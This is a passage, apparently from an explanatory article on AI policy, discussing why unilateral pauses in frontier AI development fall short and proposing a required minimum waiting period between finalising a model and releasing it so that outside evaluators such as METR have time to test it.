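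Any national scheme also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, which would allow several extra weeks of testing per release but not a halt of several years. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*).

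The most direct rule for protecting testing would require every developer selling in the same market to wait a minimum period between finishing the final version of a model and releasing it to the public. The rule would need a strict definition of "final", because evaluators may learn late which version the company plans to release, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
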